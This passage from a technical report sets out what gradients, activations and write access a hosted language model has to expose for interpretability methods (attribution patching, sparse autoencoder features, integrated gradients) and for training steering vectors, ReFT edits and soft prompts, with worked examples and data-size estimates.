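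Gradients at the outputs are simpler still. Each head's contribution enters h′ₗ by addition, so its gradient is G(h′ₗ), the same vector for every head in the layer. The gradient at the MLP's output is G(hₗ). A researcher can therefore compute one score per component from the residual-stream gradients and each component's contribution on the two prompts. Many programs store a head's output as a shorter vector, before the matrix W converts it into a contribution to the stream. The researcher then needs either W or the gradient at the shorter vector. Both give the same score, since G · (WΔz) equals (WᵀG) · Δz, where Δz is the change in the shorter vector.

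The gradients for the query, key and value inputs are harder to separate. In GPT-2 small, the last term of the second equation is a sum of 36 vectors, which cannot be recovered from the sum alone. A researcher who has the layer's attention and normalization weights can compute them by running that layer locally, forward from hₗ₋₁ and backward from G(h′ₗ). This is practical for an open model that is too large to run in full, because running one layer at a time needs far less memory. If the weights are secret, the host must return the separate gradients or compute the edge scores itself.

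### Sparse autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues write an activation as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus the part that it fails to reconstruct:

a = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Here cᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its decoder direction (the vector it adds to the reconstruction), b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. Raising cᵢ by a small amount moves a by that amount along vᵢ. By the chain rule,

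∂f/∂cᵢ = vᵢ · ∇ₐf,

and the gradient with respect to ε is just ∇ₐf. If ∇ₐf is (0.5, −2) and the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the feature's gradient is 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3. If the feature's activation is 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other, its score is −3 × −1.3 = 3.9.

The encoder vector, by contrast, serves as the seed when the feature is itself the objective.

The host needs no information about the autoencoder for these scores. The researcher requests a, a′ and ∇ₐf, then locally runs the encoder on both activations and takes the dot products. The scores of all features plus the score of the error equal the attribution patching score of the whole activation, so the researcher can use this sum to check the code quickly. Sending the activation's gradient also requires less data than sending one gradient per feature. For example, the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained have 64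 features for every entry of the activation.

Marks and colleagues mention this approach but instead insert the autoencoder into the forward pass, replacing a with the sum above, so that the software computes feature gradients automatically. The sum equals a, so the model's outputs do not change, but the backward pass is incorrect in two places.

The first problem is the error, which the program computes as ε = a − â, where â is the reconstruction. Raising a feature raises â and lowers ε by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and every feature's gradient is zero. A stop-gradient, which treats ε as a constant in the backward pass, prevents the cancellation. But it also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through the error, so those layers receive only the gradient that passes through the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through rule that copies the gradient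 from just after the insertion to just before it, which gives earlier layers the same gradients as in the original model.

A host that allows insertion must therefore support both backward rules and compute a replacement during the run. Leaving out the error ε would avoid the special rules, but every later activation would shift, and the gradients would be those of the altered model. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

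Computing edges between features requires backward passes that start inside the model. To find how an earlier feature affects a later active one, a researcher can seed the backward pass with the later feature's encoder vector and take the dot product of the resulting gradient with the earlier feature's decoder direction. This takes one backward pass per later feature. When the later node is an error vector, Marks and colleagues use the objective's gradient at the error as a fixed seed, so two passes are enough.

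Computing an edge between residual-stream features one layer apart takes a further step. The returned gradient includes effects that travel through the attention and MLP features in between, which already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues subtract these effects, computing them as products of derivatives along the indirect routes. A host that accepts seed vectors at any activation can supply every term.

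### Integrated gradients

All of the methods so far take the gradient at a single point, which can be misleading if the objective levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. F rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, it increases by 1. The gradient at the input is 0, however, so multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, which gives 2, twice the true change.

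For integrated gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, the attribution to entry i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over sample points. Dividing the line from 0 to 2 into four equal parts and sampling the middle of each gives x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

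The attributions to all entries must add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, lets researchers check whether they have taken enough samples. Sundararajan and colleagues sample at the end of each part of the line instead of the middle, so four samples fall at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Common software sets the gradient to 0 at the bend, x = 1, so the average gradient is 0.25 and the attribution is 0.5, while the actual change is 1. With 100 samples, the attribution is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 samples usually bring the total within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The completeness check needs the value of the objective at both ends of the line, so a host should return values as well as gradients.

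Completeness does not show that the baseline or the path was a good choice. Suppose F is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to it. A path that raises the first number to its final value before raising the second attributes the whole change to the second number. Both results satisfy completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses this freedom to replace the straight line with other paths. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.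 Researchers can choose the path if the host accepts gradient requests at any point, but not if it accepts only a baseline and a number of steps.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as a baseline, though they acknowledge that it is not a valid input. In their translation example, they set every token's embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. The method therefore needs write access to the embedding at each position separately. If the host offers only a weighted loss and the objective is nonlinear, each sample point also needs new weights, which require an extra forward call.

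### Interpolating the input or each component

Hanna and colleagues combine the average along a line with edge scores in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes it as a way to make the discovered circuits more faithful to the model. Let e be the sequence of input embeddings for the clean prompt and e′ the sequence for the corrupted one. The score of the edge from u to v is

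(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥf(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m.

At each step, the researcher overwrites only the input embeddings. The model recomputes everything after them, and one backward pass gives the gradients at all receivers. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 steps, so the method takes five backward passes regardless of how many layers the model has. With m = 1, the only step uses the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to ordinary edge attribution patching.

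The intermediate points also make the KL divergence usable. If its reference is the output on the clean prompt, its gradient is zero only at the final step, so the other steps can still contribute to the score. But completeness does not extend to the edge scores, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between an activation's endpoints. The embeddings move along a straight line, but activations deeper in the model generally follow curves.

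Marks and colleagues instead interpolate each component separately. They keep the clean prompt, overwrite one activation with values at ten points on the line between a and a′, and average the gradients with respect to that activation. Completeness applies because the activation itself moves along the line. As the number of points increases, the score converges to the exact activation patching effect, which a single patched forward pass can confirm.

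Interpolating at every component requires write access to each one and many more passes than EAP-IG. A program cannot interpolate two components in the same run if one feeds the other, because overwriting the later one would erase the effect of the earlier one. It has to work through the model in stages, so the number of passes grows with depth. An 80-layer model has 160 attention and MLP outputs, so interpolating each at ten points takes 1,600 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. Marks and colleagues could use the slower method because they worked with small models.

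Components in the same layer can share a run, which keeps the method practical with thousands of features. The method then computes gradients at points where all of these components have moved together. By completeness, the components' scores add up to the effect of patching them all at once, but an individual score may differ from the effect of patching that component alone.

What a host must expose also depends on how a method overwrites activations. Hanna and colleagues describe a variant in the AutoCircuit software that mixes each component's current output with its stored corrupted output, at every component in the same run. Each current output depends on the changes already made to earlier components, so a researcher can't compute the replacements in advance. A host that accepts only fixed replacement vectors therefore can't run this variant in one request. The host would need to accept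 an instruction to scale the current activation and add a supplied vector.

At the other extreme, Hanna and colleagues test a method that averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, with no points in between. It takes two backward passes on ordinary text, and they found it competitive with EAP-IG on most of their tasks. For the function F above, the gradients 0 and 1 average to 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The estimate is correct only because the bend lies exactly halfway. With an input of 4, F still increases by 1, but the estimate becomes 2. The method still gives some protection against a flat endpoint when the host doesn't allow write access.

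### The size of the answer

In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the gradients of the residual stream after every layer contain 80 × 8,192 × 1,000, or about 655 million, numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is about 1.3 GB per text. If the host also sends the activations from both prompts, the total triples. If the model has 64 heads per layer, one score for each head and each MLP, summed over positions, makes only 80 × 65 = 5,200 numbers, or about 10 kB.

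| Returned quantity | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream gradients after every layer | 655 million | 1.3 GB |
| Gradients at every query, key, value and MLP input | 126 billion | 253 GB |
| Edge scores, summed over positions | 39.7 million | 79 MB |
| Head and MLP scores at each position | 5.2 million | 10 MB |
| Head and MLP scores, summed over positions | 5,200 | 10 kB |

The edge figures assume that every head has its own keys and values. Many large models share these among several heads, which lowers the totals. Even then, sending the separate gradients for thousands of prompts is hardly practical, while the edge scores remain manageable.

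Integrated gradients on the input embeddings returns less data, about 16 MB per sample point for the same text. Returning the gradients for 300 points separately would take 4.9 GB. The host can average them first and send 16 MB, but then the researcher can't see where along the line the gradient changes.

Summing over positions also discards information, since a head that helps at one token and hurts at another may score near zero. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when their prompts share a template, because each position then plays the same role in every prompt, and sum over positions when the texts vary. Keeping positions separate takes only 10 MB per text in this example, so a host has little reason to require summing.

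## What training a steering vector or a prompt requires by definition

Training a steering vector or a soft prompt requires a new gradient at every step, computed with the current version of the vector or prompt in place. A host that computes gradients only for runs on text with nothing inserted can therefore supply at most the first update.

Some steering vectors need no gradients. A common method runs the model on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers and averages the differences between their activations, which requires only read access to the activations. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that such vectors often fail to affect the text the model then writes. In their example, the prompt is a question about buried gold followed by the answer to keep it secretly. They add a vector meant to encourage wealth-seeking, but the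 model continues by recommending honesty. They therefore train the vector on the probabilities of whole responses.

### A vector added at one layer

Let hₜ be the residual stream at token position t after some layer, v the steering vector and α its strength. Steering replaces hₜ with

h̃ₜ = hₜ + αv

at every position t in a chosen set P. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss L with respect to h̃ₜ. Changing v by a small amount δ shifts each h̃ₜ by αδ, which changes the loss by αδ · gₜ. Adding up the positions gives

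∇ᵥL = α Σ gₜ, summed over t in P.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) derives the factor α with the same chain rule. The terms for different positions add up because the streams at those positions after the same layer don't affect one another until the next layer's attention.

Suppose the stream has two entries, α is 2, and the gradients at three positions are (0.4, −0.1), (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.1). They sum to (0.3, 0.3), and multiplying by α gives a gradient of (0.6, 0.6) for v. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves v by (−0.06, −0.06).

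To train a steering vector v, the researcher must be able to choose a layer and positions, add αv there, and get the gradient of the loss there. The formula for v's gradient doesn't include the activations. The host can sum the gradients over positions, so for a 1,000-token text and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, it returns 8,192 numbers instead of 8.2 million. The backward pass can stop at the steered layer.

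Methods differ in which token positions they modify. Cao and colleagues add the vector at every token of the question during training and at every token when the model generates text, while other methods edit only a few tokens of the prompt. A host that always steered every position would therefore compute the wrong gradient for some methods.

Training the strength takes no extra data, since its gradient is v · Σ gₜ. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trains one vector for the tutoring styles in a set of dialogues and a separate strength for each tutor. The host would have to keep each tutor's sum separate, because a single total over all dialogues would not give the gradient for each strength.

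### Edits that depend on the activation

A steering vector makes the same change whatever the activation is. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, trains small functions that compute a different change for each activation. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R and W are matrices with r rows, where r, the rank, is small, and b has r entries. The rows of R have length one and are at right angles to each other. The edit sets the coordinates of h along these rows to Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts about 2rn trained parameters for this method in a stream of width n, compared with n + 1 for a steering vector.

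Write uₜ for Whₜ + b − Rhₜ and gₜ for the gradient at the edited activation. The chain rule gives

∇_b L = Σ Rgₜ

∇_W L = Σ (Rgₜ)hₜᵀ

∇_R L = Σ [uₜgₜᵀ − (Rgₜ)hₜᵀ].

In every formula except the one for b, each gₜ appears in a product with the activation at the same position, so the sum of the gradients is no longer enough. The researcher needs hₜ and gₜ separately for every edited position.

A simpler version, DiReFT, uses Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). For example, with rank one, W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0, 1), b = 0 and h = (3, 1), W₁h + b is 3 and the edited activation is (3, 4). If the gradient g at the edited activation is (0.5, −2), then W₂g is −2, so the gradient for W₁ is −2 × (3, 1) = (−6, −2). The gradient for W₂ is 3 × (0.5, −2) = (1.5, −6). Both gradients depend on h as well as g.

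The number of edited positions is usually small. Wu and colleagues edit activations at the first five and last five prompt tokens in each of four layers. At a width of 4,096, that is 163,840 activation values per text and as many gradient values.

If a host can only add vectors that the researcher supplies, an edit at one layer takes two calls. The first returns hₜ. The researcher then computes the change, and the second call adds it and returns gₜ. Two calls are not enough for edits at several layers, such as layers 12, 20, 31 and 39, which Wu and colleagues use in their 9-billion-weight model. The change at layer 20 depends on an activation that the edit at layer 12 has already altered, so the researcher has to work from the lowest layer up, with one forward call per layer.

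The gradients at the earlier layers would also be wrong. The host treats a supplied vector as a constant, so its backward pass carries gₜ unchanged through the edit at layer 20, but the correct value is gₜ + (W − R)ᵀRgₜ. The researcher could send the missing term as a seed vector in another backward pass, once for each later edit. It is simpler for the host to accept R, W and b, apply the function during the run, and return their gradients.

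### Losses on supplied text

*ReFT* trains its edits for text generation on the likelihood of a target response. The researcher supplies a prompt x and a response y, and the loss is −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), so the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of y rather than from its own output. This loss is cross-entropy with a weight of one on response tokens and zero on prompt tokens. A service can support this training if it offers cross-entropy and accepts the edits.

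Preference losses compare two responses to the same question. Cao and colleagues use a target response r₁, which shows the wanted behaviour, and an opposite response r₂. At each step, they draw a direction d, either 1 or −1, and add dv to the activations. With p for the steered model's probabilities and p₀ for the unsteered model's, the loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

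m = dβ [log(p(r₁)/p₀(r₁)) − log(p(r₂)/p₀(r₂))].

The constant β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. Adding v should make the target response more likely relative to the other, and subtracting v should do the opposite.

This loss depends on four log-probabilities, but only two of them change with v. The reference model is the same model without the vector, so the host doesn't have to load a second one, and the researcher can compute its log-probabilities once and reuse them throughout training. Let G₁ be the gradient of log p(r₁) with respect to the steered activations, summed over the steered positions, and G₂ the same for r₂. Then

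∇ᵥL = −β σ(−m)(G₁ − G₂).

The direction d appears once in m and once in the shift dv, and the two factors cancel.

Training starts at v = 0, where both ratios are 1 and m is 0. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues give, the factor in front is −0.05. Suppose later, with d = 1, the vector has raised the target response's log-probability by 12 and lowered the other's by 8. Then m is 2, σ(−2) is about 0.12, and the factor shrinks to −0.012, so pairs the vector already separates contribute less.

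Here the researcher can skip the preliminary forward call that custom losses usually need. The two responses need separate backward passes anyway, so if the host returns the log-probability and gradient for each, the researcher can compute m afterwards and combine G₁ and G₂ locally. This doesn't work if the host sums the gradients over a whole batch, in which case the researcher has to send a weight for each response.

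The first step of plain gradient descent from zero produces a steering vector that is a multiple of the gradient. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) similarly equates one descent step on a preference loss with steering at a strength equal to the learning rate. That step changes the model's activations, not its weights.

Wu and colleagues propose a preference loss called RePS that doesn't hold the steered model close to the original, because they want to train unusual behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. RePS still uses the unsteered model's log-probabilities to set a multiplier, although they call it reference-free. The multiplier on the steered response is the ordinary response's log-probability minus the steered one's, with a minimum of 1, so log-probabilities of −40 and −100 give a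 multiplier of 60. RePS also divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, since otherwise long responses count for more. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* reports that long tutor replies caused this problem, which made its trained vector too strong at full strength.

For the opposite direction, RePS doesn't subtract the vector. It removes the part of the activation that points along w, the vector in training:

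h̃ = h − max(h · w, 0) w / ‖w‖².

This edit and its gradient both depend on h. The same training run therefore needs only an added vector for half of its loss, but needs either the activations or a host that can apply the edit for the other half.

### Losses on later activations

A steering vector can be trained without target text, which is useful when a researcher doesn't know in advance what behaviour to look for. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the MATS research programme, trains a vector of fixed length at an early layer (for example, layer 6) to cause the largest possible change at a later one (layer 10). The post argues that a small vector with an unusually large effect must point in a direction that the later layers use, and reports that random vectors of the same length usually do little more than rephrase the answer.

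If the measure of change is the sum of squared distances between steered activations zₜ and unsteered activations zₜ⁰ at the later layer, the backward pass starts there with the seed 2(zₜ − zₜ⁰) at each position and runs back to the steered layer. As with other objectives on activations, weighted log-probabilities are not enough. The researcher needs to read the later layer's activations and place seeds there, or the host needs to offer this particular loss. Both the forward and backward passes can skip every layer above the later one, which saves compute.

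At v = 0 the two sets of activations are equal, so the seed and the gradient are zero and training never starts. The procedure therefore starts from a random vector, and different random starts can lead to different behaviours. This method would fail on a host that always initialized vectors at zero, as Cao and colleagues do for their preference loss. The post's method also keeps vectors from separate runs at right angles to each other so that they don't all find the same behaviour. The researcher can enforce this constraint and the fixed length locally after each step.

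### Soft prompts and prefixes

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) train soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the text, by minimizing the cross-entropy of the correct answer. A soft prompt of five vectors for their 11-billion-parameter model has 20,480 parameters.

The gradient for each prompt vector is the gradient at the input embedding in its position, summed over the examples in a batch. Each position has its own vector, so the gradient is not summed over positions. The backward pass has to run through every layer, whereas for a steering vector it can stop at the layer where the vector is added.

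The host must accept vectors in place of token IDs and reserve positions for them. It should also document exactly where the vectors enter the model, since some models rescale their embeddings or add positional information just after the lookup. If the host can only add vectors to the existing embeddings, the researcher can fill the positions with any placeholder token and train an offset from its embedding. The offset can produce any embedding, and the gradient is the same as when training the embedding directly. This works even if the host keeps the embedding table secret.

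Keeping the embedding table secret matters more for choosing where a prompt's training starts. Lester and colleagues got the best results in their smaller models by starting from the embeddings of the possible answers, such as class names. A researcher without the table can start from the same point by using the answer tokens as placeholders and learning shifts to their embeddings, starting from zero.

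Prefix tuning also trains vectors for positions before the text, but at every layer. According to *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the activations at these positions are free parameters that affect everything to their right. In the attention formulation in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the method trains one key kⱼ and one value vⱼ per head for each prefix position j. The prefix needs no queries because later tokens use it only through its keys and values.

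Take one head with keys of length n. Let aᵢⱼ be the proportion of attention that token i gives to prefix position j, qᵢ the token's query, oᵢ the weighted average of values it receives, and gᵢ the gradient with respect to oᵢ. Differentiating the attention formula gives

∇L for vⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ gᵢ

∇L for kⱼ = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ [gᵢ · (vⱼ − oᵢ)] qᵢ.

The value's gradient depends on how much attention the prefix position receives, while the key's gradient depends on whether more attention there would help. The key's gradient therefore depends on the difference between vⱼ and the current average.

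Text-generation services already store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefix tuning needs write access to this cache and gradients at the entries the researcher supplied. The backward pass can treat those entries as inputs and stop there. Gradients at the input embeddings would not be enough, because a prefix's keys and values in deeper layers need not correspond to any input vectors.

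### Choosing real tokens

Soft prompts are hard to read, so researchers who want a readable prompt have to choose tokens from the vocabulary. Because tokens are discrete, an optimizer can't move from one to another in small steps, and gradient methods for tokens estimate the effect of replacing one token with another.

The table lookup that gives a token's embedding has no derivative with respect to the row number. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe the standard way round this. Represent the token by a one-hot vector o, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. If E is the embedding matrix, with one row per token, the embedding is Eᵀo. This product gives the same result as the lookup but has a derivative. With g for the gradient at the input embedding, the gradient with respect to o is

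Eg,

which contains one score for each token in the vocabulary. Token w has the score e(w) · g, where e(w) is its embedding. The estimated change in the loss from replacing the current token c with w is the difference between their scores, (e(w) − e(c)) · g. This is the same linear approximation as in attribution patching, with the embedding as the activation.

Suppose the current token has embedding (1, 0), two candidates have (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and g is (0.5, −0.2). The scores are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.9, so the swaps should change the loss by −0.7 and −1.4. The second candidate has the larger predicted decrease, but the prediction is less reliable because that candidate is further from the current token. Methods therefore keep a list of promising candidates and test them with ordinary forward passes.

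*HotFlip* (2017) used one-hot gradients to choose replacement characters for text classifiers. Estimating the effects of all swaps this way takes one backward pass, whereas computing them exactly would take a forward pass for each swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. *AutoPrompt* (2020) scores whole tokens by e(w) · g to build prompts that draw out a model's knowledge. It leaves out the current token's score, which doesn't affect the ranking at one position. That score does matter when comparing swaps at different positions, as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) does to pick the best combination of position and token.

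If the embedding matrix E is public, the host only has to return the gradient g, and the researcher can multiply it by E. *AutoPrompt* compares the computation this takes to that needed for the model's output logits. If E is secret, the host has to do the multiplication. For a 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this produces a million scores, but the host can return only the 512 best candidates at each position, or 5,120 in total. That is enough for most searches, but the researcher should be able to exclude tokens before the host selects the candidates. For example, a search for a prompt that leads to the word "dog" tends to repeat "dog" unless the researcher forbids it.

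### Prompts that excite an internal feature

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, to learn what that part responds to. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the search found that a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e." also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be rare in a dataset.

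They maximize

f − (λ/n) Σ H,

where f is the activation of interest, n is the number of tokens, and the sum of the cross-entropies H measures how unlikely the model finds the prompt's own text. Without this term, the search produces gibberish. A host must therefore offer an objective inside the model and combine it with one on the outputs. If it accepts only one at a time, the researcher can add the two gradients, at the cost of an extra backward pass.

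In the cross-entropy term, each prompt token is both an input to later predictions and the target of the prediction before it. The gradient g at the input embedding covers only the token's role as an input. As a target, token w adds (λ/n) log p(w) to its score, where p(w) is its probability given the tokens before it. A host that returns Eg for the combined objective would omit this target term unless its software also used the one-hot vector as the target.

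If the starting prompt doesn't activate a sparse autoencoder feature, the feature's gradient is zero for every token and can't guide the search. The researcher can instead maximize the feature's value before the cutoff at zero, by using the encoder vector as the seed whether or not the feature is active. A host that offers a fixed menu would have to include this pre-cutoff value.

Searches of this kind use far more forward passes than backward passes. Thompson and colleagues keep 8 prompts and make 32 variants of each for 300 rounds, which takes 2,400 backward passes and 76,800 forward evaluations. The host must therefore also return the value of f efficiently for large batches. Cardoso and colleagues replace about half of the gradient-guided swaps with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which requires no gradients. Gradient-free search is also possible, but it still needs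 the value of f. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that methods with only black-box access produce fluent text but can't directly target a chosen activation.

### Losses on text the model writes

A researcher might prefer to train a steering vector v on the quality of the model's own answers, as rated by a person or another model. Ordinary gradients can't do this because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. With the random draw held fixed, a tiny change in v almost always leaves the token the same, so the derivative is zero. At the values of v where the token changes, the derivative doesn't exist.

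The losses on supplied text avoid the problem because the tokens are fixed and only their probabilities change. Policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, extend this to sampled text. If R(y) is the rating of text y, the average rating is Σ p(y)R(y) over all possible texts. Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

∇ Σ p(y)R(y) = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇ log p(y).

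The right-hand side is the average of R(y)∇ log p(y) over texts y that the model generates. The researcher can therefore estimate it by sampling some texts, rating them, and averaging R(y)∇ log p(y) over the sample.

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and "yes" is rated 0 and "no" is rated 1. Let θ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The derivative of log p("no") with respect to θ is −0.8, so the formula gives 0.2 × 1 × (−0.8) = −0.16. Differentiating the average rating directly gives the same result. With only a few samples, the estimate may be far off, and if none of the samples is "no", it is zero. Subtracting a constant, such as an average of earlier ratings, from every rating reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

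The gradient call only needs to support a weighted cross-entropy, where the weight on every token of the sampled text is the negative of that text's rating. The ratings can come from anywhere, because the host never has to differentiate them. But the host must be able to generate text with the current vector applied, and the log-probabilities it differentiates must come from the same distribution as the samples. If the host samples only from the most likely tokens but differentiates the full distribution, the average over samples no longer equals the gradient of the expected rating.

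### Running the optimizer

The optimizer can run on the researcher's machine or on the host. If it runs on the researcher's machine, the researcher sends the current vector and a batch of texts at each step, and the host returns a gradient. If it runs on the host, the researcher uploads the texts and settings once and receives the trained vector at the end.

The amount of data in a round trip depends on what the researcher trains. For a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number and with separate keys and values for every head, the sizes are as follows:

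| Trained object | Numbers sent each way per step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 8,192 | 16 kB |
| LoReFT of rank 4 at one layer | 65,540 | 131 kB |
| Soft prompt of 100 vectors | 819,200 | 1.6 MB |
| Prefix of 10 positions at every layer | 13.1 million | 26 MB |

These figures assume that the host sums the gradients over the batch.

The number of steps varies even more. Wu and colleagues train on 72 pairs of responses in batches of 6 or 12, going through the data 6 to 18 times, for a total of 36 to 216 steps. At one second per round trip, the round trips in the longest run would take less than four minutes. Lester and colleagues use 30,000 steps, which would take more than eight hours. Their default prompt of 100 vectors for the 11-billion-weight model has 409,600 numbers, so the full run would transfer about 25 GB in each direction. Client-run training is therefore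 practical for steering vectors but slow for soft prompts trained this way.

Researchers usually train a vector more than once. Wu and colleagues report doing about 1,000 runs to choose settings such as the learning rate and layer. The runs are independent, so a researcher can send requests from different runs at the same time. The host can process these requests together if it can add a different vector to each text in a batch.

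A client that runs the optimizer locally can choose its own method. Cao and colleagues use AdamW, Lester and colleagues use Adafactor, and the post on latent behaviours uses AMSGrad with a fixed vector length. LoReFT has to keep the rows of R at right angles. Wu and colleagues draw a new steering strength at random during training. A client can do all of this without the host's knowledge, because the host receives only the vector to add. A server-run loop needs an explicit option for each of these choices, as well as a way to save intermediate results. For example, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares vectors after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data at up to nine layers.

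Training on the server works well for standard losses on supplied text, because the host already has everything it needs to compute them. It has little advantage when people or a model on the researcher's side rate the texts, because the host must send out each new batch of samples and wait for the ratings before the next step.

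## Experiments on the accuracy of gradient attribution

Attribution patching uses an ordinary gradient at one point to estimate the effects of activation patching, which actually swaps the activations. Comparisons of the two methods show that the estimates are almost perfect for some effects and miss others altogether. Some corrections to attribution patching require the host to support second derivatives or altered backward rules. Others need only ordinary gradients and extra runs with overwritten activations. In an experiment that timed both kinds, one of the corrections using only ordinary gradients and extra runs was the most accurate for its running time.

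### Where a single gradient fails

The error depends heavily on which activation the researcher scores. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports a median error of 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. For MLP neurons, the median error is 35.2% at the input of the neuron's nonlinear function and 4.3% at the output. Swapping the input has the same true effect as swapping the output, because the input determines the output. But an estimate at the input approximates the function's curve with a straight line, while an estimate at the output uses the actual change in the function's output. A host that returns values and gradients after the nonlinear function therefore lets researchers avoid much of the error for MLP neurons without any correction.

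The estimates for sparse autoencoder features also correlated strongly with the exact effects, at 0.9996 or better for about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The choice of objective mattered less than the choice of activation. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, scored at the input of the nonlinear function, the error was 33.3% for a raw logit, 38.9% for a logit difference and 40.9% for a log-probability.

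The median error can be low even when the error for an important component is large. One head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names, which helps the model finish prompts such as the one about John and Mary. The head's exact effect on this name task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would miss it.

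In some models, the estimates fail for a whole class of components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates with exact effects on 100 pairs of such name prompts in eight models. The correlation between the two was 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar failure in one of two robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and scored the layers of the module that generates the movements. Attribution and activation patching correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089 in π0.5. For swapped directions, attribution estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in four layers of π0.5, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the swapped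 directions raised the correlation in π0.5 only to 0.097.

The two robot models differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause, and neither model generates text. The comparison does show that checking gradient attribution on one model doesn't guarantee its accuracy on another. Researchers need to run exact patching on at least a sample of components in each model they study.

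### Correcting with second derivatives

Attribution patching assumes that the objective f keeps the same slope as the activation a moves by δ to its new value. A second-order correction also accounts for the change in slope:

f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ δ · ∇f + ½ δ · Hδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and Hδ is a Hessian-vector product. For example, if f is a³ and a moves from 1 to 2, the true change is 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3. The second derivative there is 6, so the correction adds 3 and gives 6. Splitting the move into two steps of 0.5, with fresh derivatives at the start of each, gives 6.75.

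The host has to differentiate a gradient for one step, and for several steps it must also accept writes so that the researcher can set the activation to each intermediate point. Calculating the curvature of the patched neuron's own nonlinear function is not an adequate substitute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that the curvature of the whole network differed from this local value by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the local value produced errors above 750%.

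The paper tests the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Some of the results are as follows:

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
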